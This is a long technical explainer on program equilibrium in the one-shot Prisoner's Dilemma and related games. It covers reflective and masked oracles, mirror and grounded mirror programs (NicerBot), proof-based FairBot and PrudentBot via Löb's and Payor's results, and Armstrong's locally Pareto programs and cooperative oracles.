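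Ratification requires that an action still look best once the agent has settled on it, and this favors defection. If the agent settles on cooperating, it concludes that its copy will cooperate too. Defecting would then raise its payoff from 2 to 3, so cooperation fails the test. If it settles on defecting, it concludes that its copy will defect, and switching to cooperation would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0, so defection passes. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes passes. Richard Jeffrey added ratification to evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good the news of taking them would be, so that the theory would give the same answers as causal decision theory.

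The parallel with reflective oracles is closest where an agent has a reason to randomize. In the Death in Damascus problem, a man must be in either Damascus or Aleppo at midnight, and he will die if Death is in the same city. Death is good at predicting where he will be. Deciding on either city gives him evidence that the other would be safer, so neither decision passes the test. Flipping a coin passes, provided Death can't predict how it will land. Separate calls to a reflective oracle guarantee this because they are independent.

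In HiLo, playing high and playing low both pass, as they do with suitable reflective oracles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what an agent should do when several options pass or none does is an open problem.

### Masked oracles

Jessica Taylor, a co-author of the 2015 paper, kept the oracle but tried to replace the causal comparison with a version of updateless decision theory. Under that theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* had used a similar idea, representing the decision-maker as a computational process that can be correlated with others. An agent following Yudkowsky's theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

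Taylor uses a masked oracle, which changes an ordinary oracle's answer to a single query, (E, 1/2), so that it is always yes or always no. The masked oracle answers every other query with the same probabilities as the original oracle.

The agent still outputs the real oracle's answer to (E, 1/2), but E now simulates the whole world twice, once with the answer forced to yes and once with it forced to no. E then flips a coin weighted by the difference in utility, using the same formula as before. This requires nothing beyond the existing oracle, because E can intercept calls about itself during the simulation and pass all other calls to the real oracle.

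When an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, both players output the answer to (E, 1/2). If the answer is yes, both cooperate and get 2 each, and if it is no, both defect and get 1 each. E therefore outputs 1 with probability 2/3, so the real oracle answers yes and both players cooperate. We set up the same comparison by hand at the start of the section, but masking finds the copy automatically.

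The same approach also works for Newcomb's problem. If the answer is forced to yes, the agent takes only the opaque box, which the predictor has filled, and gets $1,000,000. If the answer is forced to no, the agent gets $1,000. E outputs 1 with probability about 0.999, and the agent takes one box.

### Where masking fails

Masking affects only calls that repeat the agent's query exactly. Suppose the opponent runs the same program with an extra line that does nothing. Its machine, E′, always gives the same results as E, but the query (E′, 1/2) differs from (E, 1/2), so masking does not change its answer. If the opponent cooperates with probability y, E computes an expected payoff of 2y with the answer forced to yes and 1 + 2y with it forced to no, which is the causal comparison again. E outputs 1 with probability 1/3, so the agent defects. The opponent defects for the same reason.

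Changing the threshold has a similar effect. If a predictor in Newcomb's problem queries (E, 0.51) instead of (E, 1/2), the mask doesn't change the prediction, and the agent takes both boxes. Taylor, writing as jessicata in the *Forum Digest*, called her own formalism unsatisfactory because the agent acts as if its decision determined only what its exact copies do.

The agent also fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor asks about A, the agent's program, instead of E, though A is the more natural program to ask about. In the real world, the choice of question makes no difference to a correct prediction, because A outputs the answer to (E, 1/2). But when E masks the answer to (E, 1/2), the answer to (A, 1/2) does not change. E therefore calculates that taking both boxes pays an extra $1,000, so the agent takes both and gets only $1,000.

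The predictor is wrong in that simulation because the masked oracle still answers no to (A, 1/2), even though A outputs 1 with certainty when the answer to (E, 1/2) is forced to yes. This can happen because a masked oracle need not be reflective. It can be wrong even where masking leads to cooperation. For example, against an exact copy, E outputs 1 with probability 2/3 under either mask, but one of the two masked oracles answers no to (E, 1/2).

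### Why a reflective replacement may not exist

Taylor considered replacing the masked oracle with a reflective oracle that gives the forced answer and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original. The forced answer would then affect every query that depends on it, including the predictor's query about A. But such an oracle may not exist. For example, if a machine M always outputs 1, every reflective oracle must answer yes to (M, 1/2), so no reflective oracle can give a forced answer of no.

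An agent's own machine can have the same problem. In HiLo, we could build an agent that compares its payoff of 2 under the oracle that always answers yes with its payoff of 1 under the oracle that always answers no, and so chooses high. This agent has a new machine, E, which outputs the result of the comparison. If the comparison favors high whichever oracle E runs with, then E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 under every oracle. No reflective oracle can then answer no to (E, 1/2), so the always-no oracle used in the comparison isn't reflective.

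Agents that choose by searching for proofs have a similar difficulty. If such an agent can prove that it won't cooperate, then in ordinary logic it can also prove that if it cooperates it will get a million dollars, or nothing, or anything else. One remedy is for the agent to take an action as soon as it proves that it won't, so that a sound proof system can't contain such a proof. Taylor noticed the resemblance but didn't know how well the remedy would carry over to oracles.

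The extension theorem partly solves this problem. It lets us fix the answer to (E, 1/2) and still have an oracle that is reflective on all other queries. If we fix that answer as yes, A outputs 1, so the new oracle has to answer yes to (A, 1/2) as well. The predictor then correctly fills the opaque box. But the theorem doesn't determine which of the many possible extensions to use, or give E a way to consult one when it has access only to the real oracle. It also doesn't guarantee anything about a differently written copy, E′, because the correct answer about E′ depends on what E′ computes, and forcing an answer about E need not change that.

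Participants at the MIRIx workshop tried conditional probabilities instead. They defined an evidential equilibrium, in which each player takes the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 0.99 and both defect with probability 0.01. A player's expected payoff is then 2 given cooperation and 1 given defection. As the 0.01 shrinks toward zero, mutual cooperation becomes an evidential equilibrium. The example gives defection a small probability because conditional probabilities are undefined for an action that never happens.

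A commenter on the *MIRIx Stanford report* pointed out that this definition seems to count far too many outcomes as equilibria. Since the unchosen actions have almost no probability, we can choose their consequences freely. In Matching Pennies, both players choosing heads would be an equilibrium, although the second player then loses every time. We only need to assign the remaining probability to both choosing tails, where the second player also loses. The person who proposed the definition agreed that it was probably wrong and suggested another, then added that the replacement seemed wrong too.

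## Programs that cooperate if the oracle predicts cooperation

Masked oracles and evidential equilibria change how an agent compares its two actions. A designer can instead submit a program that skips the comparison, queries the oracle about the opponent, and follows a fixed rule, such as cooperating when the oracle predicts cooperation. If both players do this, each program's probability of cooperating depends on the other's. A consistent outcome is a pair of probabilities that fits both programs' code and the answers of some reflective oracle. Some rules allow only one consistent outcome, while others allow several, in which case the outcome depends on the oracle.

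We derive the outcomes and payoffs for these programs ourselves from the definition of a reflective oracle. As before, a player who cooperates with probability x against an opponent who cooperates with probability y gets 1 + 2y − x.

### Threshold programs

A threshold program queries whether its opponent cooperates with probability above t, and cooperates if the answer is yes. Suppose both players submit one, with the same t strictly between 0 and 1, and that they cooperate with probabilities x and y. There are three cases:

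- If y is above t, the first program cooperates for certain. Then x = 1, which is also above t, so y = 1.
- If y is below t, the first program defects for certain. Then x = 0, which is below t, so y = 0.
- If y is exactly t, the second program is randomizing. It can do so only if x is exactly t, where the oracle's answer is free.

The consistent outcomes are therefore (1, 1), (0, 0) and (t, t), which give each player payoffs of 2, 1 and 1 + t, respectively. As in HiLo, the code is the same in all three cases and only the oracle differs.

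Two threshold programs with t below 1 are not a program equilibrium under any reflective oracle. Suppose the oracle gives (1, 1) and t is 1/2. A player can switch to a program that ignores its input and cooperates with probability 0.51. The threshold program then cooperates for certain, so the deviator gets 1 + 2 − 0.51 = 2.49, while the threshold program gets only 1.02. For any t below 1, a deviator that cooperates with probability just above t gets almost 3 − t, which is more than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. The same deviation also raises the deviator's payoff in the other two cases, where the oracle gives (0, 0) or (t, t).

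Setting t to 1 removes this deviation, but then the oracle never has to answer yes, because no probability is above 1. It must answer no if the opponent cooperates with probability below 1, and it may give either answer if the opponent always cooperates. When two copies of the program play each other and the oracle answers yes about both, they cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching. But by the extension theorem, some reflective oracle answers no to every query with threshold 1, since a no at that threshold is never wrong. With that oracle, the program defects against every opponent, including programs that always cooperate.

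### Mirror programs

A mirror program draws its threshold at random from 0 to 1, so it cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. This removes the jump at t that made threshold programs exploitable. An opponent that cooperates with probability b against a mirror program gets 1 + 2b − b = 1 + b. This increases with b, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which gets it 2.

The incentives are right, but when two mirror programs play each other, their code doesn't determine how often they cooperate. It only requires their probabilities of cooperating, x and y, to be equal, so every equal pair is consistent. Since the two programs query the oracle only about each other, each of these pairs occurs with some reflective oracle. With one oracle both programs always cooperate, with another both cooperate 37% of the time, and with a third both always defect.

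If both mirror programs cooperate with probability p, each player gets 1 + p. When p is below 1, either player could do better by submitting a program that always cooperates, because the other player's mirror program would then always cooperate too. So two mirror programs are a program equilibrium only under oracles that make both cooperate with probability 1.

Small differences between the programs can also prevent cooperation. Suppose the opponent is a biased mirror program that cooperates with probability 0.01 lower than the program it faces, which it can do by adding 0.01 to its random threshold before each comparison. The mirror program requires x = y, and the biased one requires y = x − 0.01 unless that would be negative. Both conditions hold only when x and y are 0, so both programs defect under every reflective oracle.

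### Grounded mirror programs

Jessica Taylor described a remedy in a forum comment, under the name NicerBot. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without consulting the oracle, and otherwise it acts as a mirror. We call this a grounded mirror program. If its opponent cooperates with probability b, it cooperates with probability

g = ε + (1 − ε)b.

A grounded mirror program's probability of defecting is 1 − ε times its opponent's. If two such programs play each other with ε = 0.1, each one's probability of defecting is 0.9 times the other's, and therefore 0.81 times itself. Only a probability of 0 satisfies this, so both programs always cooperate, whichever reflective oracle they use. Both also always cooperate when a grounded program plays a plain mirror program, because the grounded program's probability of defecting must then be 0.9 times itself.

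To check whether two grounded mirror programs are a program equilibrium, suppose one player switches to any other program, which cooperates with probability b. That player gets

1 + 2g − b = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)b.

If ε is below 1/2, this payoff increases with b and reaches its maximum of 2 at b = 1. The player already gets 2, so switching programs doesn't help, however the oracle affects b. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium under every reflective oracle. At ε = 1/2 every opponent gets 2, and above 1/2 defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating.

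With ε = 0.1, three opponents that cooperate with fixed probabilities get these payoffs:

| Opponent cooperates | Grounded mirror cooperates | Opponent's payoff | Grounded mirror's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Half the time | 0.55 | 1.6 | 1.45 |
| Always | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The best-responding agent defects here too, so it gets 1.2, while a program that always cooperates gets 2.

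This calculation assumes that the opponent halts. If it runs forever, some reflective oracles can assign probability 1 to its cooperating under completion, and the grounded mirror program then cooperates. If the rules of the game counted running forever as defection, the opponent would get a payoff of 3. The rules therefore have to exclude programs that might not halt, or score them by the completed probability that the oracle uses.

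The exact form of the grounding matters too. The forum post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* objects that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. This is true of the version it describes, which cooperates with a probability ε higher than the predicted one. With ε = 0.1, an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time makes that program cooperate for certain and gets 1 + 2 − 0.9 = 2.1. Taylor's version cooperates only 91% of the time against the same opponent, which gets 1.92. The post also objects that NicerBot does not look like something a general decision theory would produce, and this applies to both versions, since a designer has put in the disposition to cooperate by hand.

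### How much grounding is enough

Grounding also limits the damage from small differences. If a grounded mirror program with ε = 0.05 faces the biased program that cooperates 0.01 less often than it does, then

g = 0.05 + 0.95(g − 0.01),

which gives g = 0.81. The biased program cooperates with probability 0.80. It gets 1.82, less than the 2 it would get by always cooperating, so the bias doesn't pay. With a plain mirror program in the same position, both players get 1.

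More generally, if the bias is δ, the biased program cooperates with probability 1 − δ/ε, or 0 if δ is larger than ε. With a bias of 0.01, it cooperates with probability 0.8 when ε is 0.05 and never cooperates when ε is 0.01. A larger ε makes cooperation more stable, but it also increases the payoff of opponents that always defect. Against these opponents, the grounded mirror program gets 1 − ε, while defecting would get it 1.

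Oesterheld told Filan that it is unclear how much a program should punish an opponent for cooperating 95% of the time instead of always. He added that robustness in this literature is an intuitive notion that nobody has turned into a formal solution concept like Nash equilibrium. The grounded mirror program with ε = 0.05 is lenient, cooperating with probability 0.9525 against an opponent that cooperates a fixed 95% of the time.

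### Running the opponent without an oracle

Grounding also fixes the method that failed at the start, in which two programs each run the other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) analyzes a program that cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. The program needs only an ordinary computer with a source of random numbers.

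When two such programs play each other, A runs B, which runs A, and so on, but each program in the chain has a chance ε of cooperating without running anything. The chain therefore ends with probability 1. The last program cooperates, and each program above it copies the move below, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The end of the chain corresponds to the first round.

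The deviation calculation is the same as for the oracle version, as long as the opponent halts. The largest workable ε depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld 2022) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for defecting against a cooperator, and, as in our game, 1 for mutual defection. A defector then gets 1 + 3ε, which is no better than 3 if ε is at most 2/3. With our payoffs the bound is 1/2.

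Without an oracle, the programs take longer to run. A chain contains 1/ε programs on average. If ε is 0.05, the average is 20, and about 0.6% of chains contain more than 100. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post from August 2026, identifies long running times as a weakness of this approach. The oracle version usually needs only a few queries.

With three players, the simulation version may never finish. Suppose each program cooperates with probability ε, and otherwise runs both others and cooperates only if they both do. Each program then starts 2 − 2ε others on average. With ε = 0.1, that average is 1.8, and the probability that the process ever ends is only 1/9. Cooper and colleagues describe this process as "a hydra of simulations." The same can happen with two players if one program runs the other twice to estimate how often it cooperates.

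An oracle ensures that the three programs halt, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation. If each program uses the oracle to reproduce one output from each of the others, all three must cooperate with the same probability x, where

x = ε + (1 − ε)x².

With ε = 0.1, the equation has two solutions, x = 1 and x = 1/9. So grounding guarantees full cooperation for two players but not for three players using this rule. The smaller solution is also the probability that the simulation version halts, because both calculations lead to the same equation.

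Cooper and colleagues keep programs that simulate each other from running forever by giving them all the same sequence of random numbers. Each program reads the sequence until it finds a number below ε, and the position of that number determines how many earlier rounds it simulates. It then runs the other programs with the start of the sequence removed, so they simulate fewer rounds and the process must end. The programs can reach any achievable payoffs that give each player more than their minimax value. Cooper and colleagues also prove that, without shared random numbers, programs that work by simulation cannot reach all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows.

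### Other equilibria remain

A cooperative program equilibrium doesn't rule out worse ones. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, as are two best-responding agents. Two copy-recognizing programs cooperate in equilibrium, but a copy-recognizing program defects against a grounded mirror program. With ε = 0.1, the copy-recognizing program then gets 1.2 and the grounded mirror program gets 0.9. A player who expects the opponent to submit a copy-recognizing program should submit the same one.

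The equilibrium between grounded mirror programs also has a weakness. If one player switches to a program that always cooperates, neither player's payoff changes, but the other player can then get 3 by defecting. The grounded mirror program does not discourage the first switch, because its action depends only on how often the opponent cooperates with it, not on whether the opponent would have punished defection.

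### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues study programs that look for a proof of what the opponent will do, instead of predicting or simulating it. One such program, FairBot, which they credit to Vladimir Slepnev, cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Its theorems include facts about programs because we can encode a program as a number.

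If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. A grounded mirror program sometimes does, because of ε.

When two FairBots meet, both cooperate. Both defecting also seems consistent, as it is for two mirror programs, and one might expect both proof searches to fail, since each FairBot needs a proof about the other before it cooperates. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) reports that Critch had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists asked what two FairBots would do, without hints, and that all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first.

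The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb proved about formal systems such as Peano arithmetic. If the system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues argue as follows:

1. From the programs' code, Peano arithmetic proves that if A is provable then B is true, and that if B is provable then A is true.
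2. It follows that if A and B are both provable, both are true.
3. If the combined statement "A and B" is provable, then so are A and B separately. So Peano arithmetic proves that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".

Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it searches for, and both cooperate. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so it also works if they are written in different programming languages.

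To prove Löb's theorem, we assume that a system proves "if S is provable, then S" and show that it also proves S. Using a trick similar to quining, we construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then S" is provable, and so is "L is provable", because the system can check a proof of L. Together these make S provable. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves that if L is provable, S is provable. Combining this with our assumption, it proves "if L is provable, then S". That sentence is equivalent to L, so the system proves L. Since L is provable, S is provable too, by the reasoning above.

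### Why proof search has only one solution

A FairBot facing itself corresponds to a Henkin sentence, which is a sentence that asserts its own provability. By Löb's theorem, every such sentence is provable. If "provable" is replaced with "predicted by the oracle", the closest counterpart is the earlier program that queries (M, 1/2) about itself and outputs the answer. This program has several possible outputs, whereas a Henkin sentence has only one possible truth value.

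The code of two FairBots gives the conditions "A is true exactly when B is provable" and "B is true exactly when A is provable". In the announcement of their paper, Barasz and colleagues explain that such conditions have a unique fixed point whenever each program's action depends only on what is provable about the programs' actions. Two mirror programs instead have the conditions x = y and y = x, which every equal pair of probabilities satisfies.

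We can see why by calculating the FairBots' actions level by level, using what logicians call Kripke semantics. At each level, a statement counts as provable if it is true at all lower levels. Level 0 has nothing below it, so every statement counts as provable there. The action that persists as the levels increase is what the program really does:

| Program | Level 0 | Level 1 | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|
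| **FairBot against FairBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **FairBot against a program that always defects** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

Each level depends only on the levels below it, so the calculation can have only one result, whereas the mirror programs' conditions have no bottom level to start from. Level 0 has much the same function for FairBot as ε has for a grounded mirror program, but it doesn't make FairBot end up cooperating with a defector. FairBot's cooperation at level 0 disappears at the next level, while a grounded mirror program cooperates with a defector with probability ε.

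Uniqueness alone doesn't produce cooperation. Suppose a program defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and cooperates otherwise. Two such programs prove that they both defect, and therefore defect, by the same argument with the actions exchanged. Barasz and colleagues observe that the outcome depends on which action requires a proof. The choice of default doesn't matter with an oracle, because the oracle has to be right about both cooperation and defection, but a proof search can fail to prove something true.

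### A simpler proof of cooperation

Recent forum posts have looked for an easier argument than the one through Löb's theorem. They use a condition due to James Payor, under which a program cooperates if it can prove "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates". When the program faces itself, its cooperation, C, is true exactly when "if C is provable, then C" is provable. Payor's lemma states that C is then provable, in a few steps:

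1. If C is true, then "if C is provable, then C" is true as well.
2. So if C is provable, "if C is provable, then C" is provable.
3. By the program's rule, the provability of that statement makes C true. We have therefore proved "if C is provable, then C".
4. Since we have proved this statement, it is provable, and by the program's rule, C is true.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* puts the proof that a group of such programs cooperates at about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an argument that has to prove Löb's theorem first.

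In March 2026, *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* gave another measure of simplicity. A Kripke frame is a set of possible worlds in which some worlds are visible from others, and a statement is provable in a world if it is true in all the worlds visible from it. Suppose a program with Payor's rule defects. Then in some world visible from the actual one, its cooperation is provable but its opponent defects. If the opponent uses the same rule, its defection there requires a second world, visible from that one, in which the first program defects. But the first program's cooperation is provable in the first visible world, so it must cooperate in the second, which is a contradiction. This argument goes two worlds deep, while the paper's argument for the original FairBot needs four.

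The post interprets the two worlds as the player imagining the opponent and the opponent imagining the player. *Is there only one FairBot?*, from August 2026, reports that Payor's condition is equivalent to FairBot's. Substituting "it is provable that the opponent cooperates" for the program's own cooperation in Payor's condition gives a theorem of provability logic. Since the condition has only one solution, the two programs must always act alike. So although the post's interpretation suggests a new kind of program that reasons about what would happen if it cooperated, Payor's rule only simplifies the proof that the programs cooperate.

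The August post also considers programs that use only what is provable about the opponent's action toward them, without testing the opponent against third programs. It asks whether FairBot is the only such program that cooperates with itself and never cooperates with a defector. If so, designers who use proofs have much less choice than those who use an oracle, who get a different grounded mirror program for every ε between 0 and 1/2.

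### Proof searches that end

Provability is undecidable, so no ordinary program can implement FairBot as described. A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. Critch studies a version that examines all proofs up to k characters long and defects if none of them shows that the opponent cooperates.

If k is too small, both searches fail and both programs defect. Critch proves that two FairBots with limit k cooperate once k is large enough, using a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Suppose a statement p depends on k, and the system proves for every k that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, the system also proves p(k) for every k above some value. Here, p(k) is the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate.

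The programs don't have to be identical or have the same limit. Critch's theorem applies to any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a short enough proof that the opponent does. Both cooperate if their limits are large enough and increase sufficiently with the length of the opponent's code. Critch's Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as ours, so each player gets 2.

Critch points out that cooperating benefits these programs because the opponent analyzes their source code, and that this analysis happens before they output their decisions. He concludes that causal decision theory is inadequate for describing such programs. A causal theorist could reply, as with a mirror program, that the designer caused the opponent's response.

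As Cooper and colleagues point out, it may also be hard or impossible to prove what an opponent will do if its program is difficult to interpret, as a large neural network is. An agent can run such a program without understanding how it works.

### Programs with different methods

Two players may choose different kinds of robust program. Oesterheld shows in his 2022 note that FairBot and the simulation version of the grounded mirror program still cooperate with each other. The grounded program cooperates if FairBot does, either immediately or by copying it, and FairBot can prove this from the grounded program's code. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the grounded program cooperates. Together, these facts imply that if the grounded program's cooperation is provable, the grounded program cooperates. By Löb's theorem, FairBot can then prove that the grounded program cooperates, so both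 programs cooperate.

The note covers programs that run their opponents rather than query an oracle. The same argument should work for an oracle version if the proof system can express the conditions for a reflective oracle. This is because a grounded mirror program cooperates with every certain cooperator under all such oracles. A plain mirror program would then cooperate with FairBot as well, because the argument doesn't use ε.

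FairBot cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could safely defect against them and get a payoff of 3. PrudentBot, another program from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against programs that always cooperate, which gives players a reason not to replace a conditional program with one of these.

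PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot only if it can prove that FairBot finds no proof that a defector cooperates. This requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. Barasz and colleagues therefore give PrudentBot a stronger proof system for its second test. In the comments on the March 2026 post, the author reports running into the same problem when trying to design a version of PrudentBot based on Payor's rule.

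A grounded program cooperates with probability ε even against a defector, so Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot requires only that its opponent defect against a defector with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, PrudentBot and the grounded program both cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and the grounded program cooperates only with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, for example, both cooperate if θ is 0.9 but not if it is 0.95. When θ is at most 1 − ε, any two of these programs cooperate and form a program equilibrium, as does either of them paired with FairBot. The copy-recognizing program defects against all of them.

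### Predictions with a starting point

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* tries to give predictions the starting point that makes proof search work. In its model, a player receives a string of letters, C for cooperation and D for defection. The first letter is a sample prediction of the opponent's action, the next is the opponent's prediction of the player's action, and so on. The string may be empty, so each program needs a rule for that case.

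To find the outcome, we give one player an empty string and record its action. The other player receives that action as its prediction, the first player then receives both actions, and so on forever. Each player's probability of cooperating is its long-run frequency of cooperation in this sequence. More than one set of predictions may be accurate, but the programs' responses at the start determine which one applies.

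The post's counterpart to FairBot cooperates if the string is empty and otherwise copies the string's first letter. Against itself, it produces an endless row of C's. Against a program that always defects, it can cooperate at most once, when it moves first, so its long-run probability of cooperating is 0. It therefore matches the results of a mirror program with a good oracle and avoids the small losses of a grounded mirror program. Like PrudentBot, a longer rule in the post cooperates with itself and with this program but defects against programs that always cooperate.

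A commenter doubts that real agents could use this method. The agents would have to work out the long-run predictions themselves and guard against opponents that copy them when the string is finite but defect when it is infinite. The commenter expects each agent would have to prove that the other follows the same scheme, which would require an argument like the one for two FairBots. But agents that can make that argument can use it to cooperate directly.

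## Choosing the better consistent outcome: locally Pareto programs and cooperative oracles

The code of two mirror programs allows them to cooperate in every game or defect in every game, and the oracle determines which they do. A designer can either write a program for which bad outcomes are inconsistent, or keep the programs as they are and use only reflective oracles that lead to good outcomes.

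Both approaches need a standard for comparing outcomes without favoring either player, and the usual one is Pareto optimality. A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and no player worse off. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available outcome is a Pareto improvement on it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates with probability x against an opponent who cooperates with probability y gets 1 + 2y − x. If both players raise their probability of cooperating by the same small amount h, each gains 2h − h = h. They can do this unless one of them already cooperates for certain. If the first player does, the second can gain only by cooperating less, which makes the first worse off. So an outcome is Pareto-optimal exactly when at least one player always cooperates. This includes mutual cooperation, but also the outcome in which one player always cooperates and the other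 always defects, with payoffs 0 and 3.

### A program that moves toward joint improvements

Stuart Armstrong designed a program, which we call a locally Pareto program, that looks for joint improvements and takes a small step toward any it finds. It first uses the halving search to estimate its own probability of cooperating and its opponent's, each to within a small error δ. It then checks whether some pair of actions, one for each player, would certainly raise both payoffs if both players chose them slightly more often. If so, the program takes its own action from that pair with probability ε, and the rest of the time it cooperates with the probability it estimated for itself. If it finds no such pair, it cooperates with its estimated probability. The step size ε is small but much larger than δ.

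Because the program queries the oracle about itself, its estimate must match what it does. Suppose δ is 0.001, ε is 0.1, and the program estimates that both players cooperate half the time. More cooperation would help both, so it cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Its estimate of 0.5 is off by 0.05, far more than δ, so this outcome is inconsistent.

More generally, a step from p toward cooperation adds ε(1 − p), and the error δ can hide this only if 1 − p is at most δ/ε, which is 0.01 in our example. So in a consistent outcome, either the program cooperates at least 99% of the time, or it finds no joint improvement because one player almost always cooperates. Both cases are close to Pareto-optimal, whatever program the opponent uses.

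Against an opponent that always defects, the only Pareto-optimal outcome is for the program to cooperate, so it cooperates at least 99% of the time and gets almost nothing, while the defector gets almost 3. Two copies of the program can end up near any Pareto-optimal outcome, including one where one copy gets 0 and the other gets 3.

### A guaranteed minimum, and larger demands

Armstrong's repair adds a check at the start of the program. The program defects if its payoff is certain to be below the minimax value of 1, even allowing for errors in the estimates.

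Against an unconditional defector, the program's payoff is 1 − x. If x were clearly above 0, the check would make the program defect, so x would be 0. If x were 0, the program would pass the check and step toward cooperation, so x would be 0.1. The only consistent value is slightly above 0, about the size of δ, where the oracle's random answers occasionally let the program pass the check. If x is 0.001, for example, the program takes the step in 1% of games and cooperates in a tenth of those, so the defector gains almost nothing.

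When two copies meet, their payoffs sum to 2 + x + y, so they can't both be below 1. At least one copy therefore passes the check and takes steps toward cooperation, and those steps are consistent only near a Pareto-optimal outcome. Neither copy can get much less than 1, because it would then defect, and a defector always gets at least 1. The possible payoffs run from about 1 and 2.5, through 2 each, to 2.5 and 1, and the oracle selects among them.

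Raising the minimum to get a higher payoff can instead lead both players to defect. With a minimum of 2, two copies can still cooperate, but mutual defection also becomes consistent, because both payoffs are then below 2 and the check makes both programs defect. With a minimum of 2.25, mutual defection is the only consistent outcome. The payoffs never add up to more than 4, so at least one player gets less than 2.25 and defects. The other player then gets at most 1, so it defects too.

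Armstrong therefore replaces the minimum with a set of acceptable pairs of payoffs. For example, suppose a program accepts an outcome only if its own gain is at least k times its opponent's, where a player's gain is its payoff minus the 1 it would get from mutual defection. Setting k to 0 gives the guaranteed minimum of 1, and setting it to 1 means the program never accepts cooperating more often than its opponent.

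Two copies with k = 1/2 get between 1.6 and 2.2 each. Two copies with k = 2 defect, apart from errors of about the size of δ, because no outcome gives each player twice the other's gain unless both gains are zero. A program with k = 2 can cooperate with one whose k is 1/2, and they get 2.2 and 1.6 respectively. In general, programs with demands j and k can cooperate if j times k is at most 1. A program with a larger demand gets more from lenient opponents but can cooperate with fewer programs.

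### Where small steps fail

The program searches only for improvements reachable by small steps, which is enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in every game. In the Stag Hunt, two players each get 4 if both hunt the stag. A player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts the stag alone gets 0. If the players hunt the stag with probabilities x and y, the first player's expected payoff is 4xy + 3(1 − x).

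If both players raise their probabilities of hunting stag by a small h, this payoff changes by about h(4x + 4y − 3), so the step helps only if x + y is above 3/4. When both players always hunt hare, no small step helps, so two locally Pareto programs can get stuck with a payoff of 3 each.

Armstrong considers a version that keeps raising its probability of hunting the stag until it reaches 3/8, even at a loss. Two copies then reach the point where small steps start to help, and both end up hunting the stag. To reach the same outcome with an unmodified program, one player has to raise its probability to 3/4 alone. But if its opponent always hunts hare, it hunts the stag three quarters of the time and gets 3/4 instead of 3.

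Independent randomization also limits the payoffs players can reach. Suppose we raise the payoff for defecting against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 3 to 6. The players could then average 3 each by flipping a shared coin to decide which of them defects. If they randomize separately, the best they can do with equal payoffs is 7/3 each, by cooperating two thirds of the time. Armstrong's program can reach the higher payoffs only if both players can see a common source of random numbers.

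### What each player considers fair

The other approach leaves the programs as they are and selects the oracle. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017), a series of forum posts based on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, introduced this idea. Every program comes with a utility function, which its designer could write as a comment in the source code. A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle that leads to a Pareto-optimal outcome among those that the programs allow. With such an oracle, two mirror programs always cooperate. Garrabrant stresses that the oracle must still give correct answers and the programs must still follow their code, so the selection matters only when several outcomes are consistent.

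According to a comment on the second post of *Cooperative Oracles*, the researchers originally wanted a stronger result. They were trying to improve on NicerBot, the grounded mirror program, which loses a little to defectors. They wanted either a program that cooperates with itself under every reflective oracle and is never exploited, even slightly, or a proof that no such program exists. A plain mirror program with a cooperative oracle avoids the losses to defectors, but its cooperation with itself depends on the choice of oracle.

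The second post describes the selection as a kind of bargaining. Each player has a fair set, the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited, though the player may be happy to exploit others. The procedure picks a Pareto-optimal outcome from those that lie in every player's fair set.

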